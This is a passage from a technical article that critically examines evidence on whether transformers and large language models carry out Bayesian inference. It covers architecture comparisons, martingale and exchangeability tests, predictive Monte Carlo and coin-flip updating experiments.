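The study also trained other architectures of similar size. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a stack of ordinary layers without attention. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control what its state keeps and discards. Mamba is a newer recurrent design whose rule for updating its state depends largely on the current input. In an additional task, associative recall, the network had to retrieve the item that had appeared earlier with a given cue.

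| Architecture | Bijection error (bits) | Hidden Markov error (bits) | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | about 0.01 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | about 0.01 | failed | 0.5% (chance) |
| MLP | failed | about 0.4 | failed |

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra explain the pattern by splitting inference into three abilities. Belief accumulation is collecting evidence about something fixed, such as a pairing. Belief transport is carrying a belief forward as the hidden state changes. Random-access binding is looking up an item by its content. In their account, transformers have all three, Mamba has accumulation and transport but struggles with binding, LSTMs have only accumulation, and MLPs have none.

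This summarizes the table neatly, but other experiments make it doubtful as a claim about what the architectures can do. *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2024) reports that MLPs learned from examples in the input about as well as transformers with the same computing budget. *On Limitation of Transformer for Learning HMMs* (Hu, Liu and Jin, 2024) reports that recurrent networks tracked hidden Markov models more accurately than transformers and learned faster. Hu, Liu and Jin's networks each faced a single fixed process, whereas the LSTM in the wind tunnel had to apply new probabilities in every sequence, so both results can be right. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra accept that their comparison describes what each architecture achieved under standard training, and that better tuning might narrow the gaps.

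The ranking of the top two on hidden Markov models is also uncertain. The transformer's error in this comparison was 0.049 bits, several hundred times its error of 0.000075 bits in the main experiment. The lower error would have put it far ahead of Mamba.

An earlier version of the study called attention necessary for this kind of inference. Mamba does well on both of the original tasks without attention, so the expanded version attributes success to content-based routing, in which information moves according to the content of the input. But the authors also say that the LSTM solved the bijection task without learning content-based routing. If so, that task doesn't require it.

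### Inside the transformer

An attention head computes a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for every position. The better a position's key matches the query, the more weight the head gives to that position's value. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra examined these vectors in the trained transformers and inferred a three-stage mechanism.

According to the paper, the first layer sets up the hypotheses. Its keys for different symbols are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so a query can match one symbol without matching others. One head in this layer matters far more than the rest, and removing it alone badly damages the predictions. The paper calls this arrangement a hypothesis frame, with a separate slot for each hypothesis. However, the keys distinguish 20 symbols, while a hypothesis about the whole code pairs each of the 20 inputs with an output. Any procedure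 that checks whether a symbol has already occurred has to tell the symbols apart, so the orthogonal keys are as useful for keeping a list of symbols already seen as for Bayesian inference.

The middle layers then eliminate hypotheses. Queries match many keys weakly in early layers, but in deeper layers they match mainly the keys of symbols that are still possible. Removing any one layer raises the error more than tenfold, which the authors take as evidence that each layer performs its own step of the elimination.

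The sharpening shows that by the deeper layers the network has separated the possible symbols from the others. The layer removals are weaker evidence about the procedure it uses. Deleting one of the counters from the table program described earlier would also ruin its predictions, although that program never computes a posterior. A large error after removing a layer shows that the rest of the network relied on it, but the error would look much the same whether the layer eliminated hypotheses, copied a list or rescaled a vector for the next layer.

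In the final stage, the late layers make the posterior more precise. On bijections, the attention outputs lie along a smooth curve, ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior. After 100,000 training steps, the low-entropy points were bunched together, and by 150,000 steps they had spread out along the curve. The attention patterns hardly changed between those steps, while the predictions improved, mostly at late positions where few possible outputs remain. The researchers conclude that the network first learns where to send information and then how to encode the belief more finely.

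The attention patterns settle before the predictions do, which is an interesting finding about training. The curve is weaker evidence of a belief, because entropy in the bijection task depends only on the position. It is 4.170 bits at position 3 and 3.459 bits at position 10, whatever the pairs were. Ordering the points by entropy therefore also orders them by how many pairs the network has seen, so a network that only counted pairs could produce the same curve.

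The authors also trained linear maps, called linear probes, to predict the entropy of the exact posterior from activations at different points in the network. The predictions improved most across the feed-forward part of each layer, which processes each position separately. The authors infer that attention retrieves information and the feed-forward part does most of the numerical updating.

But entropy is not a linear function of the posterior, so a linear probe can predict entropy poorly even when the network represents the posterior correctly. This may be true of Mamba, which had the lowest error on hidden Markov models in the comparison, though a linear probe on its last layer explained only 40% of the variation in entropy. Its activations did form five clusters, one for each hidden state, which is closer to what one would expect from a belief about those states. The LSTM's last layer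 varied almost entirely along one dimension, and a probe there explained 0.4% of the variation in entropy. That is consistent with the LSTM's failure on the task, but a probe for entropy alone can't show what the network was missing.

### A list of used outputs

The bijection task rules out memorising complete answers. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, possible pairings, and at a thousand sequences per step, 150,000 training steps would cover less than one ten-billionth of them. But the network may still have learned something much simpler than a distribution over 20! hypotheses.

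The full Bayesian calculation starts with equal probabilities for all the pairings. After *k* − 1 pairs, (20 − *k* + 1)! pairings remain, still equally likely. Each unused output goes with the new input in (20 − *k*)! of them, so its probability is

$$\frac{(20-k)!}{(20-k+1)!} = \frac{1}{20-k+1}$$

After the factorials cancel, the answer depends only on which outputs have already occurred, not on which inputs they were paired with. A program could therefore match the ideal reasoner exactly at every position without representing any pairings. It could keep 20 tick boxes, one for each output, tick each box when its output appears, and divide the probability equally among the outputs whose boxes are empty.

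A single attention head could collect that list by averaging over all the earlier outputs, since the average would contain a little of every used output and nothing of the others. A final step that heavily penalises every output in the average would then leave the unused outputs equally likely. The trained transformer probably uses more computation than this, since it performs worse when any layer is removed. Still, because one round of averaging can solve the task, there is little reason to expect gradual elimination across the layers.

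The list, like the table program's counters, could count as a compact representation of a belief. But that wouldn't show that the network combines priors with likelihoods. Every likelihood in the bijection task is effectively 0 or 1, so there is no graded evidence to weigh.

Transformers, Mamba and LSTMs all come within about 0.01 bits of the exact answer on bijections. The transformer can access every earlier output, while the two recurrent networks must carry a record of them forward in a fixed-size state. This accuracy is therefore compatible with at least two different ways of storing the evidence.

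Different mechanisms can also arise within one type of network. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) studied one-layer transformers that learned to count how often each symbol occurs in a sequence. Some used attention to compare the symbols with each other, while others stored an inventory of the possible symbols in their feed-forward weights. The size of a network's parts determined which method was feasible, and when both were feasible, some networks showed signs of using a mixture.

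A closer parallel is *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), in which Liu, Ash and colleagues trained transformers to track the state of 19 simple machines, such as a switch that flips on some inputs but not others. The sequences were 100 steps long, and training covered at most a million of them, far too few for memorisation to work. The best networks exceeded 99% accuracy on every machine, with many fewer layers than steps.

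Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts because they replace a long chain of updates with a shallow parallel calculation. For the switch, a network can count the flips and check whether the total is odd or even, without computing the intermediate states. Such shortcuts can be perfectly correct, but the trained networks became less accurate when the number of flips was rare in the training data, as one would expect if they had learned to count the flips and then classify the count.

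Agarwal, Dalal and Misra limit their claim in a way that removes part of the conflict. They say a network implements Bayesian inference if it computes the right function from inputs to outputs, and they restrict the claim to tasks whose inference factorises sequentially, so that evidence can arrive one piece at a time. The tick-box program meets that definition on bijections, although it does not carry out the steps of Bayes' rule. The wind-tunnel results are good evidence that the networks compute the right function. The three-stage account goes further and depends on the internal evidence.

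### Longer sequences

The paper's best evidence against a shortcut comes from sequences longer than those in training. The transformer trained on sequences of 20 symbols kept tracking hidden states up to position 50, with an error that grew smoothly and stayed small. A rule that worked only at the trained length should have failed soon after position 20. The MLP was off by about 0.4 bits at every position, both within and beyond the trained range.

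The wind-tunnel result also compares well with that of Liu and colleagues, whose transformers lost accuracy sharply at unseen lengths while recurrent networks did not. But the machines differ in how long an input matters. Every flip of a switch affects the final state, so a network that loses track of one early flip gets that state wrong, whereas in many hidden Markov models old symbols soon stop mattering.

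Hu, Liu and Jin classify randomly drawn hidden Markov models as fast-mixing, meaning that only the last few symbols have much effect on the belief state. If a symbol's influence halves at every step, about a millionth of it remains after 20 steps, so a network could ignore all but the last 20 symbols and still be nearly right at position 50. The length test would be more demanding with slowly mixing processes, where early evidence remains relevant.

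A predictor that sees only a short window of recent symbols can do well on average even when mixing is slow. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that for a process with *n* hidden states, the best predictor that uses only the last *ℓ* symbols has an average KL error of at most (log *n*)/*ℓ*. For five states and a window of 20 symbols, the bound is 2.32/20, or 0.116 bits. The wind-tunnel transformer is more accurate than this bound guarantees, and the bound applies to predictions of the next symbol, not to beliefs about the hidden state. So the theorem alone doesn't explain the transformer's result, but it shows why a low average error is weak evidence that a model keeps track of the distant past.

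These transformers have far fewer than 50 layers, too few to update strictly one observation at a time over the longer sequences. They might instead combine the evidence in parallel, or start from a rough guess about an earlier state and carry out only the most recent updates. Either method could come very close to the exact posterior in a fast-mixing process.

The rise in error beyond the trained length does not establish whether the network uses a recursive update or a fixed window. Neither a perfect recursive update nor a fixed window that captured all the relevant symbols would get worse with length, so something else must contribute. Liu and colleagues found that positions not seen in training were part of the problem in their experiments. Training with randomly shifted positions helped but did not restore full accuracy.

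Agarwal, Dalal and Misra also tested the transformer with attention disabled in its top two layers. Its error was about 21 times that of the full network at length 20, the trained length, and more than 60 times at length 50. Given the averages above, that is about 0.0016 bits at length 20, which is still very accurate, and 1.7 bits at length 50, which is not much better than a guess made with no information. They conclude that late attention keeps the recursive update stable over long sequences, but a network that used late attention to fetch the most recent symbols would need it just as much.

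A transformer can learn to predict from a window of recent observations without recursively updating a belief. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) found this in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, where they trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head on sequences from a single hidden Markov model with three states. Its attention fell mostly on recent symbols, and a linear probe could recover those symbols from the activations after the attention step. The weights that turned these activations into predictions almost exactly matched the best linear predictor for a window of eight symbols, though the match hardly improved beyond a window of about six.

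The network that Dai and colleagues studied had an easier task because it could store everything about its one process in its parameters. The wind-tunnel transformer has to combine the symbols with new probabilities from each header, which no fixed set of weights on recent symbols can do. It could still use a window of recent symbols if it computed each symbol's weight from the header.

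## Working out a model's prior and posterior from its predictions

In the wind-tunnel experiments, researchers knew the exact posterior and compared a network's predictions with it. They can also start from the predictions and ask which prior and posterior would produce them. This requires no access to activations and no knowledge of the true prior, so researchers can try it on large language models too. But it only works if the model's predictions after different prompts are consistent with each other in the way Bayes' rule requires, and large models often fail tests of this consistency.

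### Exchangeability, de Finetti's theorem and the martingale property

Repeated tosses of a coin of unknown bias are exchangeable. With the two coins used earlier, heads-heads-tails, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads all have the same probability, 0.1265. A Bayesian who considers only such coins must also make the same prediction for the fourth toss after any of these sequences.

De Finetti's theorem gives the converse. If a predictor gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, for sequences of any length, then its predictions are those of a Bayesian with some prior over a latent variable, who treats the observations as independent once that variable is known. For coins with bias *θ*, a prior *π* must exist such that every sequence with *h* heads in *n* tosses has probability

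$$P(x_{1:n}) = \int_0^1 \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{n-h}\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta$$

The coin-counting program described earlier predicts heads with probability (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). It therefore gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12 and heads-tails-heads a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12. The prior corresponding to these predictions makes all biases of the coin equally likely.

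The condition about length matters because a short sequence can be exchangeable without matching any prior over coins. If someone draws both balls from an urn with one red and one blue ball, red-blue and blue-red each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. But the two balls always differ in color, whereas every prior over coins gives some probability to two heads or two tails in a row.

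The martingale property is a weaker condition that requires the expected next prediction to equal the current one. Before any tosses, the Bayesian with two coins predicts heads with probability 0.65. A head would raise this to 0.685 and a tail would lower it to 0.586. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, 0.65 and 0.35, these two predictions average 0.65. *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* (Ye and Namkoong, 2024) gives an equivalent form, in which the forecast for the next observation must equal the forecast for the one after it, given the same data.

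Every exchangeable predictor has the martingale property, but so do some predictors that are not exchangeable. For example, a program could start by predicting heads with probability 0.5, then move its prediction a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. Under its own predictions, its next prediction is equally likely to be 0.55 or 0.45, which averages to 0.5, and at every later step the expected next prediction also equals the current one. The program would therefore pass any martingale test. But it predicts 0.495 after a head and then a tail, and 0.505 after a tail and then a head, so no prior over coins reproduces its predictions.

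### Martingale tests on large models

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, use a trial of a headache drug to show why the property matters. Halfway through, the company has results for 50 of its 100 patients and uses a language model to generate the other 50. The generated patients contain no new evidence, so on average they should not change the forecast for the next real patient. If they do, the model's answer depends on how many patients it generates first. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

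In their simplest experiment, they gave each model 50 binary outcomes, drawn with a success probability of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, and had it generate 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the average outcome drifted along the generated sequence, and whether each outcome was as closely related to distant later outcomes as to the next one. For comparison, they ran the same checks on samples from an ideal Bayesian.

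Over 25 generated outcomes, most models stayed within the range expected of the Bayesian, though GPT-4 left it at two of the three success probabilities. Violations were more common over 100 outcomes. Falck and colleagues point out that long sequences give a model more chances to lapse. If a model had a 1% chance of abandoning the task at each step, it would do so at least once in 22% of the 25-outcome sequences and 63% of the 100-outcome sequences. Failures on long sequences are therefore weaker evidence about how a model updates.

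The results of the other experiments are harder to explain by occasional lapses, because Falck and colleagues used fairly short continuations and designed the checks to tolerate outliers. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property across 50 generated values. When the data were sentences about patients' symptoms and diagnoses, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed. The researchers also measured how quickly uncertainty about a coin's bias shrank as the evidence grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. The researchers concluded that their results falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian.

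All of those models are now old. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of every answer could be calculated exactly. The researchers had a model answer the same question repeatedly, with its earlier answers kept in its context. In their example with Llama, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few answers that the model had given independently removed most of the drift.

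Kim and colleagues note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not establish it. Even if a model fully passed this test, we would learn little about how it reasons about the question. For example, a program that repeatedly picks an answer at random from its list and adds a copy has the martingale property exactly. The proportions of the answers on its list would also settle, even though the program has no belief about which answer is right.

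### What a violation rules out

No prior over the coin's bias alone can explain these failures. Someone who thinks most coins are nearly fair will predict differently from someone who considers all biases equally likely, but the predictions of both are exchangeable and have the martingale property. Falck and colleagues confirmed that the choice of prior hardly affects their test. In one coin experiment, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favours low biases moved the limits of the expected range by only about 0.0001. A model that doesn't match one particular ideal reasoner may therefore have a different prior, but if its predictions depend on the order of the flips or their average drifts, it isn't doing exact Bayesian inference about a fixed coin.

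Predictions that depend on the order of the flips are still compatible with Bayesian inference over a wider set of hypotheses. A model trained on ordinary text might give some probability to a person having typed the sequence to look random, or to someone swapping the coin halfway through. Order matters under those hypotheses, so a Bayesian who gave them some probability should respond to it. But this defence can't be tested until someone specifies the hypotheses.

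The violations may also come from position encodings, which mark each token's place in the sequence. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, tested this by changing the position numbers given to Qwen2.5-7B while keeping its weights and the tokens fixed. Restarting the numbering within each example reduced the variance in predictions caused by reordering the examples by a factor of about 21, and raised the loss by only 3%. In a control task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change made the loss more than five times as large because the model could no longer identify the first example.

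They also trained small transformers on coin tosses, with and without position encodings. Without position encodings, reordering the tosses did not change the predictions, though this network pooled its inputs in a way that ignores order by design. With them, the variance across orders was at most about 0.000001, compared with 0.005 for Qwen in the earlier test. The tasks differ, but a gap this large suggests that position encodings only make order effects possible, and that training on text, where order usually matters, makes those effects large. Whatever the cause, a model whose predictions change with the order of the tosses is not an exact Bayesian about a fixed coin.

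Chlon and colleagues accept this and ask how much the violations cost. Let *b* be the Bayesian prediction, *q_g* the model's prediction when it reads the evidence in order *g*, and *q̄* the average of its predictions over orders. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,q_g) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b\,\|\,\bar q) + J, \qquad J \ge 0$$

The left side is the expected excess loss from reading the evidence in one order, and *J* is the part that averaging over orders would remove. If a Bayesian predicts heads with probability 0.65 and a model predicts 0.60 in one order and 0.70 in the other, the model's average is exactly right, so it is "Bayesian in expectation" although neither of its predictions is Bayesian. The average excess loss from using a single order is only 0.008 bits. Predictions from two readings of the same evidence can therefore differ by ten percentage points even when the excess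 log loss is small.

With 256 observations in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's predictions were 0.020 bits from the Bayesian ones for binary data and 0.039 bits for data with four symbols. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.011 and 0.022. With that much data, Bayesian predictions are nearly the same as the observed frequencies, so Chlon and colleagues also looked at short prompts. After one observation from four possible symbols, raw frequencies give the other three symbols zero probability. The smaller model's predictions were 3.3 bits closer to the Bayesian ones than to these frequencies, even after the researchers mixed a 1% uniform guess into every predictor to avoid zeros. But adding one to each count before calculating the frequencies fitted the models about as well as the Bayesian reference. This rule makes Bayesian predictions, as the coin-counting program showed, so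 the models could still be predicting from counts even though the comparison rules out raw frequencies.

*LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, made stronger claims. Its abstract claimed to prove that the model's implicit posterior converges to the true one, and that position encodings cause martingale violations that shrink roughly as (log *n*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of observations. Chlon and colleagues now state that their results do not show that transformers contain literal posterior distributions.

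The increase in loss from depending on the order of evidence is not always small. On 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages of evidence each, averaging over orders of the passages reduced the loss by about 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.014 bits for Llama-3.1-8B. Average loss can also understate the harm when someone else chooses the questions. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2024), in *Implicitly Bayesian Prediction Rules in Deep Learning*, prove that an adversary can easily exploit agents in betting if their prediction rules do not correspond to any Bayesian model.

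### Predictive Monte Carlo

If a model's predictions are exchangeable, they imply a prior by de Finetti's theorem, and a method called predictive Monte Carlo can estimate it. Aswadi and colleagues apply the method to small transformers trained on artificial data. One was trained on tosses of coins whose biases were spread evenly between 0 and 1. The researchers gave it 32 tosses, 5 ones and 27 zeros, and proceeded as follows.

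1. Draw the next toss at random from the model's prediction, add it to the sequence, and repeat until the model has generated 450 tosses.
2. Calculate the fraction of ones in the full sequence of 482 tosses. This fraction is one sample of the coin's bias.
3. Return to the original 32 tosses and generate another continuation, until there are 1,000 samples.
4. Plot the samples. Their distribution approximates the posterior that the model's predictions imply.

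Starting from an empty prompt gives the prior instead.

The samples differ because chance results early in a continuation affect the later ones. After the 32 tosses, an ideal reasoner predicts a one with probability 6/34, or 0.176. This prediction rises to 0.200 if the next toss is a one and falls to 0.171 if it is a zero. Different continuations therefore settle at different fractions of ones. By de Finetti's theorem, generating an endless continuation is equivalent to drawing a bias from the posterior and then tossing a coin with that bias forever.

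The exact posterior here is Beta(6, 28), whose density is proportional to *θ*⁵(1 − *θ*)²⁷. It has a mean of 0.176 and a standard deviation of 0.064. Stopping after 450 tosses makes little difference, since a perfect predictor would then give a standard deviation of 0.062. The transformer's samples closely matched both this posterior and the uniform prior from its training.

The same procedure works for other latent variables that can be estimated from a long sequence. For linear regression, Aswadi and colleagues fitted a line to each continuation. For processes in which each symbol depends on the one before it, they counted the transitions from each symbol to the next. The match was looser for these processes, which have 90 free probabilities to recover.

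But the method returns a distribution even when the model's predictions are too inconsistent for it to mean anything. For example, the program that moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result eventually predicts values near 0 or 1, so a long enough continuation ends in almost all heads or almost all tails. The distribution from predictive Monte Carlo would put all its weight on a two-headed or two-tailed coin, even if the prompt contained both heads and tails and so ruled out both. This happens although the program passes the martingale test exactly.

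Aswadi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check whether their transformers meet the conditions. Where the samples match a known posterior, they take the match as sufficient confirmation. On regression prompts from outside the training distribution, the samples matched neither of the two posteriors they considered, and they could not tell whether the model had a third posterior or the method had failed. They also leave open whether the method would work on large language models.

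### What predictions can and cannot settle

Aswadi and colleagues argue that comparing predictions cannot establish which prior a model has, because different priors and posteriors can lead to the same predictions. Their example is a regression with two unknown coefficients and one observation, in which the inputs (1, 1) gave an output of 1. A bell-curve prior and a prior with a sharp spike lead to posteriors of different shapes, but both posteriors have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so both give 0 as the single best guess for the output at inputs (1, −1).

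Their full predictions differ, however. For the same inputs, one reasoner expects outputs clustered around a single value and the other expects two clusters. We can therefore learn more from a model that gives a probability for every output than from one that gives only point predictions.

With a coin, a single prediction is less informative, since the probability of heads on the next toss gives only the mean of the posterior. But predictions after further tosses fill in the rest. The probability of *k* heads in a row is the product of the model's successive predictions, and for an exchangeable model

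$$P(\text{first } k \text{ tosses all heads}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^k]$$

The two reasoners from the earlier example, one certain of a fair coin and the other split between biases of 0.2 and 0.8, have the same average of *θ*^*k* for *k* = 1 but not for *k* = 2. The full list of these averages matches only one distribution between 0 and 1, so an exchangeable model's predictions after every possible history determine its prior and all its posteriors. The argument that predictions cannot separate posteriors holds for a limited set of predictions, and every real comparison uses a limited set.

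Predictive Monte Carlo uses only next-token predictions, but it takes them from many long histories and turns them into a distribution that a researcher can inspect. Aswadi and colleagues write that agreement on both the prior and the posterior indicates that the model updates its prior "via Bayes' rule". The agreement supports this as a description of the model's outputs, but the coin-counting program would give the same Beta(6, 28), and in regression, gradient descent inside the network could produce the same outputs.

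### Which prior small models learn

These methods help to determine which prior a network uses, which the optimality theorem leaves open. Suppose a network trains on a fixed set of coins whose biases the researchers drew from a much wider range. The memorising prior contains only the coins in the set, while the generalising prior covers the whole range. If the set contains just a fair coin and a coin with bias 0.8, then after 5 heads in 32 tosses, a Bayesian reasoner with the memorising prior is almost certain that the coin is fair and predicts heads with probability 0.5, while one with the generalising prior predicts heads with probability 0.176.

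The memorising prior gives the lowest training loss because no other coins occur in training. But Raventós and colleagues, as Aswadi and colleagues recount, found that transformers trained on enough different regression tasks made predictions closer to those of the generalising prior. They called the number of tasks needed the task-diversity threshold. Carroll and colleagues reported a related effect, transient generalisation, in which a network trained on an intermediate number of tasks first approaches the generalising predictions and later moves to the memorising ones.

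Aswadi and colleagues found both effects in the posteriors they recovered. With only 8 regression tasks in training, the recovered prior was concentrated near those tasks. As the number of tasks increased, the recovered posteriors moved towards the generalising posterior. With 32 tasks, the recovered posteriors first approached the generalising posterior, then turned towards the memorising one as training went on.

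In one experiment, the recovered posteriors showed a change that a direct comparison of predictions did not. The prompts contained 16 draws from urns with balls of 12 colours. Aswadi and colleagues explain that the network's predictions early in a sequence stay closer to the memorising ones. Predictive Monte Carlo continued each sequence to 255 draws, so its result also depended on the network's later predictions. If a network behaves as though it had one prior early in a sequence and another later, no single prior describes it, and the recovered distribution may not be its posterior after 16 draws.

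Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain both effects by treating training itself as a choice between the two Bayesian predictors. They model the network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising prediction *M* and the generalising prediction *G*, and calculate the log-odds of the memorising predictor after *N* training steps as

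$$\eta = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,(L_G - L_M) \;-\; \log 2\,\left(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\right)$$

The first term is the evidence from training. It grows with *N* as long as the memorising predictor's loss, *L_M*, is below the generalising predictor's, *L_G*. The second term penalises complexity, *K*, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data each predictor needs. The two predictors have equal weight when *η* is 0, and the memorising one has a weight of 0.88 when *η* is 2.

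Early in training, the complexity penalty dominates, which favours the simpler generalising predictor. Later, the memorising predictor's lower loss outweighs the penalty, and the network's predictions shift towards that predictor's. Adding tasks makes the memorising predictor more complex, so the shift takes longer. The formula implies that the time needed grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and this largely held in the trained networks. Networks with wider layers moved to memorising more readily, which the model represented as a smaller complexity penalty.

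Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only three numbers, *α*, *β* and *γ*, for each setting. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on regression, and it did about as well on urns and a classification task. The fit is impressive for so few parameters, but it covers only sequences like those in training, in tasks where two predictors describe nearly everything the networks do. The formula also describes only the networks' outputs, so a good fit doesn't require a network to compute *η* or run two predictors side by side.

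The weighted average also departs from Bayes' rule because its weights depend on training and not on the prompt. A Bayesian unsure which prior was right would revise the weights as tosses came in. After 5 heads in 32 tosses, for example, the Bayesian would shift almost all the weight away from a prior containing only the fair coin and the 0.8 coin. Fixed weights can even make the order of tosses matter when both strategies being averaged are exchangeable. An equal mixture of a program that always predicts 0.5 and the coin-counting program gives heads-heads-tails a probability of 0.109 but heads-tails-heads only 0.104. A network partway between two Bayesian strategies could therefore fail an order test even if position encodings played no part.

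Raventós and colleagues described the generalising behaviour as non-Bayesian because it is not the best response to the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that it is Bayesian under a prior over the wider range of tasks from which the training tasks came, and that researchers should ask under which assumptions a model is Bayesian. The two groups disagree more about which prior should be the standard than about what the networks do.

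### Prompts that no training hypothesis allows

Choosing between the two priors does not help when the prompt is impossible under every hypothesis in the training data. Suppose a network trained only on two-headed and two-tailed coins is given a head followed by a tail. Both likelihoods are zero, so Bayes' rule divides zero by zero and the posterior is undefined, but the network still outputs a prediction.

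In *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour*, Ujváry, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers on prompts unlike their training data. They report that the transformers sometimes generalised compositionally, combining familiar elements in new ways, even where the Bayesian posterior was undefined. The transformers were also slower than a Bayesian to commit to one of the sources that made up the training data. This slowness resembles tempered Bayesian inference, which deliberately weakens the evidence, for example by treating odds of 100 to 1 as 10 to 1. Tempering can help when every hypothesis is wrong, because a standard Bayesian may become nearly certain of the least wrong one.

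Tempering does not account for the compositional results, because a likelihood of zero stays zero when tempered. Ujváry and colleagues conclude that no generalised form of Bayesian inference based only on the training data can explain the behaviour. The restriction to training data matters because a prior that included new combinations of familiar rules would give such prompts some probability. A network's bias towards simple solutions might act like such a prior. To test that explanation, researchers would have to write down the prior first and then check whether it predicts the network's answers to new prompts.

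## How large language models revise probabilities when given evidence

Nobody knows what prior a general-purpose model has for a coin, because its expectations come from a vast amount of ordinary text. Researchers therefore either write artificial prompts that determine the right answer or check whether the model's own probabilities are consistent with each other under Bayes' rule.

### Coin flips in the prompt

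In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested open models of up to 12 billion parameters on artificial prompts. They first compared the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" as the next word after 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on". Every model gave heads the higher probability when the prompt included no earlier flips. Models without instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, mostly gave heads a probability between 60% and 80%, whatever bias the prompt stated. Instruction-tuned models did better, mainly when the stated bias was 0% or 100%.

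Actual flips had much more effect. Three flips brought Llama-3.1-8B clearly closer to the right distribution, though it still didn't fully match after 100. Larger models in the Pythia family (70 million to 12 billion parameters) were no better at using the flips, and the largest was often worse. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates are broadly Bayesian and that most errors come from poor priors. They add that this claim is about predictions, and that they are not calling the models explicitly Bayesian.

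### One wrong answer with three possible causes

A wrong prior and a faulty update can produce the same error, so it is hard to attribute an error to the prior without ruling out a faulty update. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land heads with probability 0.8, and the first two tosses are heads. The correct posterior probability that the coin is biased is 0.719, but three reasoners could answer 0.615 for different reasons. One updates correctly from a wrong prior, a second gives each toss half its proper weight in log-odds, and a third uses only the latest toss.

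| Reasoner | Before any toss | After two heads | After a further tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.500 | 0.719 | 0.506 |
| Wrong prior | 0.385 | 0.615 | 0.390 |
| Half weight | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.503 |
| Latest toss only | 0.500 | 0.615 | 0.286 |

Asking for a probability before the first toss exposes the wrong prior, and the tail separates all three. A more general design states a prior in the prompt and varies it independently of the evidence. The researcher can then fit

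$$\log \frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(h' \mid D)} = c + a \log \frac{P(h)}{P(h')} + b \log \frac{P(D \mid h)}{P(D \mid h')}$$

An ideal reasoner has *c* = 0 and *a* = *b* = 1. The half-weight reasoner has *b* = 0.5, and a model that ignores the stated prior has *a* = 0. The economist David Grether introduced the separate weights, and *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) uses them to study how people update their beliefs. A single prompt gives one equation with three unknowns, so estimating *a*, *b* and *c* requires prompts with many combinations of prior and evidence.

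Measuring how a model revises probabilities requires priors that leave room for change. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that if a model already reports 100%, supporting evidence cannot raise the figure, so the researcher cannot measure its effect. Tracking beliefs over time can also help. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), prior information improved models' choices only a little, which could have meant that they relied on it too much or too little. Their beliefs over successive rounds suggested that they relied on it too little, since the first round of data overwrote most of the prior.

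A poor prior explains the coin results best when there are few flips. If the prior has a mean of 0.7 and carries the weight of ten flips, then after 20 heads in 100 flips the predicted probability of heads is 0.245, so such a prior could explain a small remaining gap. Explaining a larger gap would require a much stronger prior or a faulty update.

### Forgetting older evidence

Gupta and colleagues also tested sequences in which the coin changed, with 50 flips at a 0.75 probability of heads followed by 50 at 0.25. Ordinary updating described the models' predictions poorly. A better description kept running totals for heads, *α*, and tails, *β*, and shrank both by a discount factor *γ* before adding each flip:

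$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + [\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + [\text{tails}], \qquad P(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

When *γ* is 1, every flip keeps its full weight. With a lower *γ*, older flips count for less, and the sum of the two totals approaches 1/(1 − *γ*), equivalent to the evidence from that many flips at full weight.

| Model | *γ*, base version | Flips held | *γ*, instruction-tuned | Flips held |
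|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 | 0.91 | 11.2 |

Gupta and colleagues describe the discount as slight, but even a discount factor of 0.88 limits the model's effective memory to about eight flips. They say that instruction tuning generally strengthens the discount, although it weakened it in Mistral.

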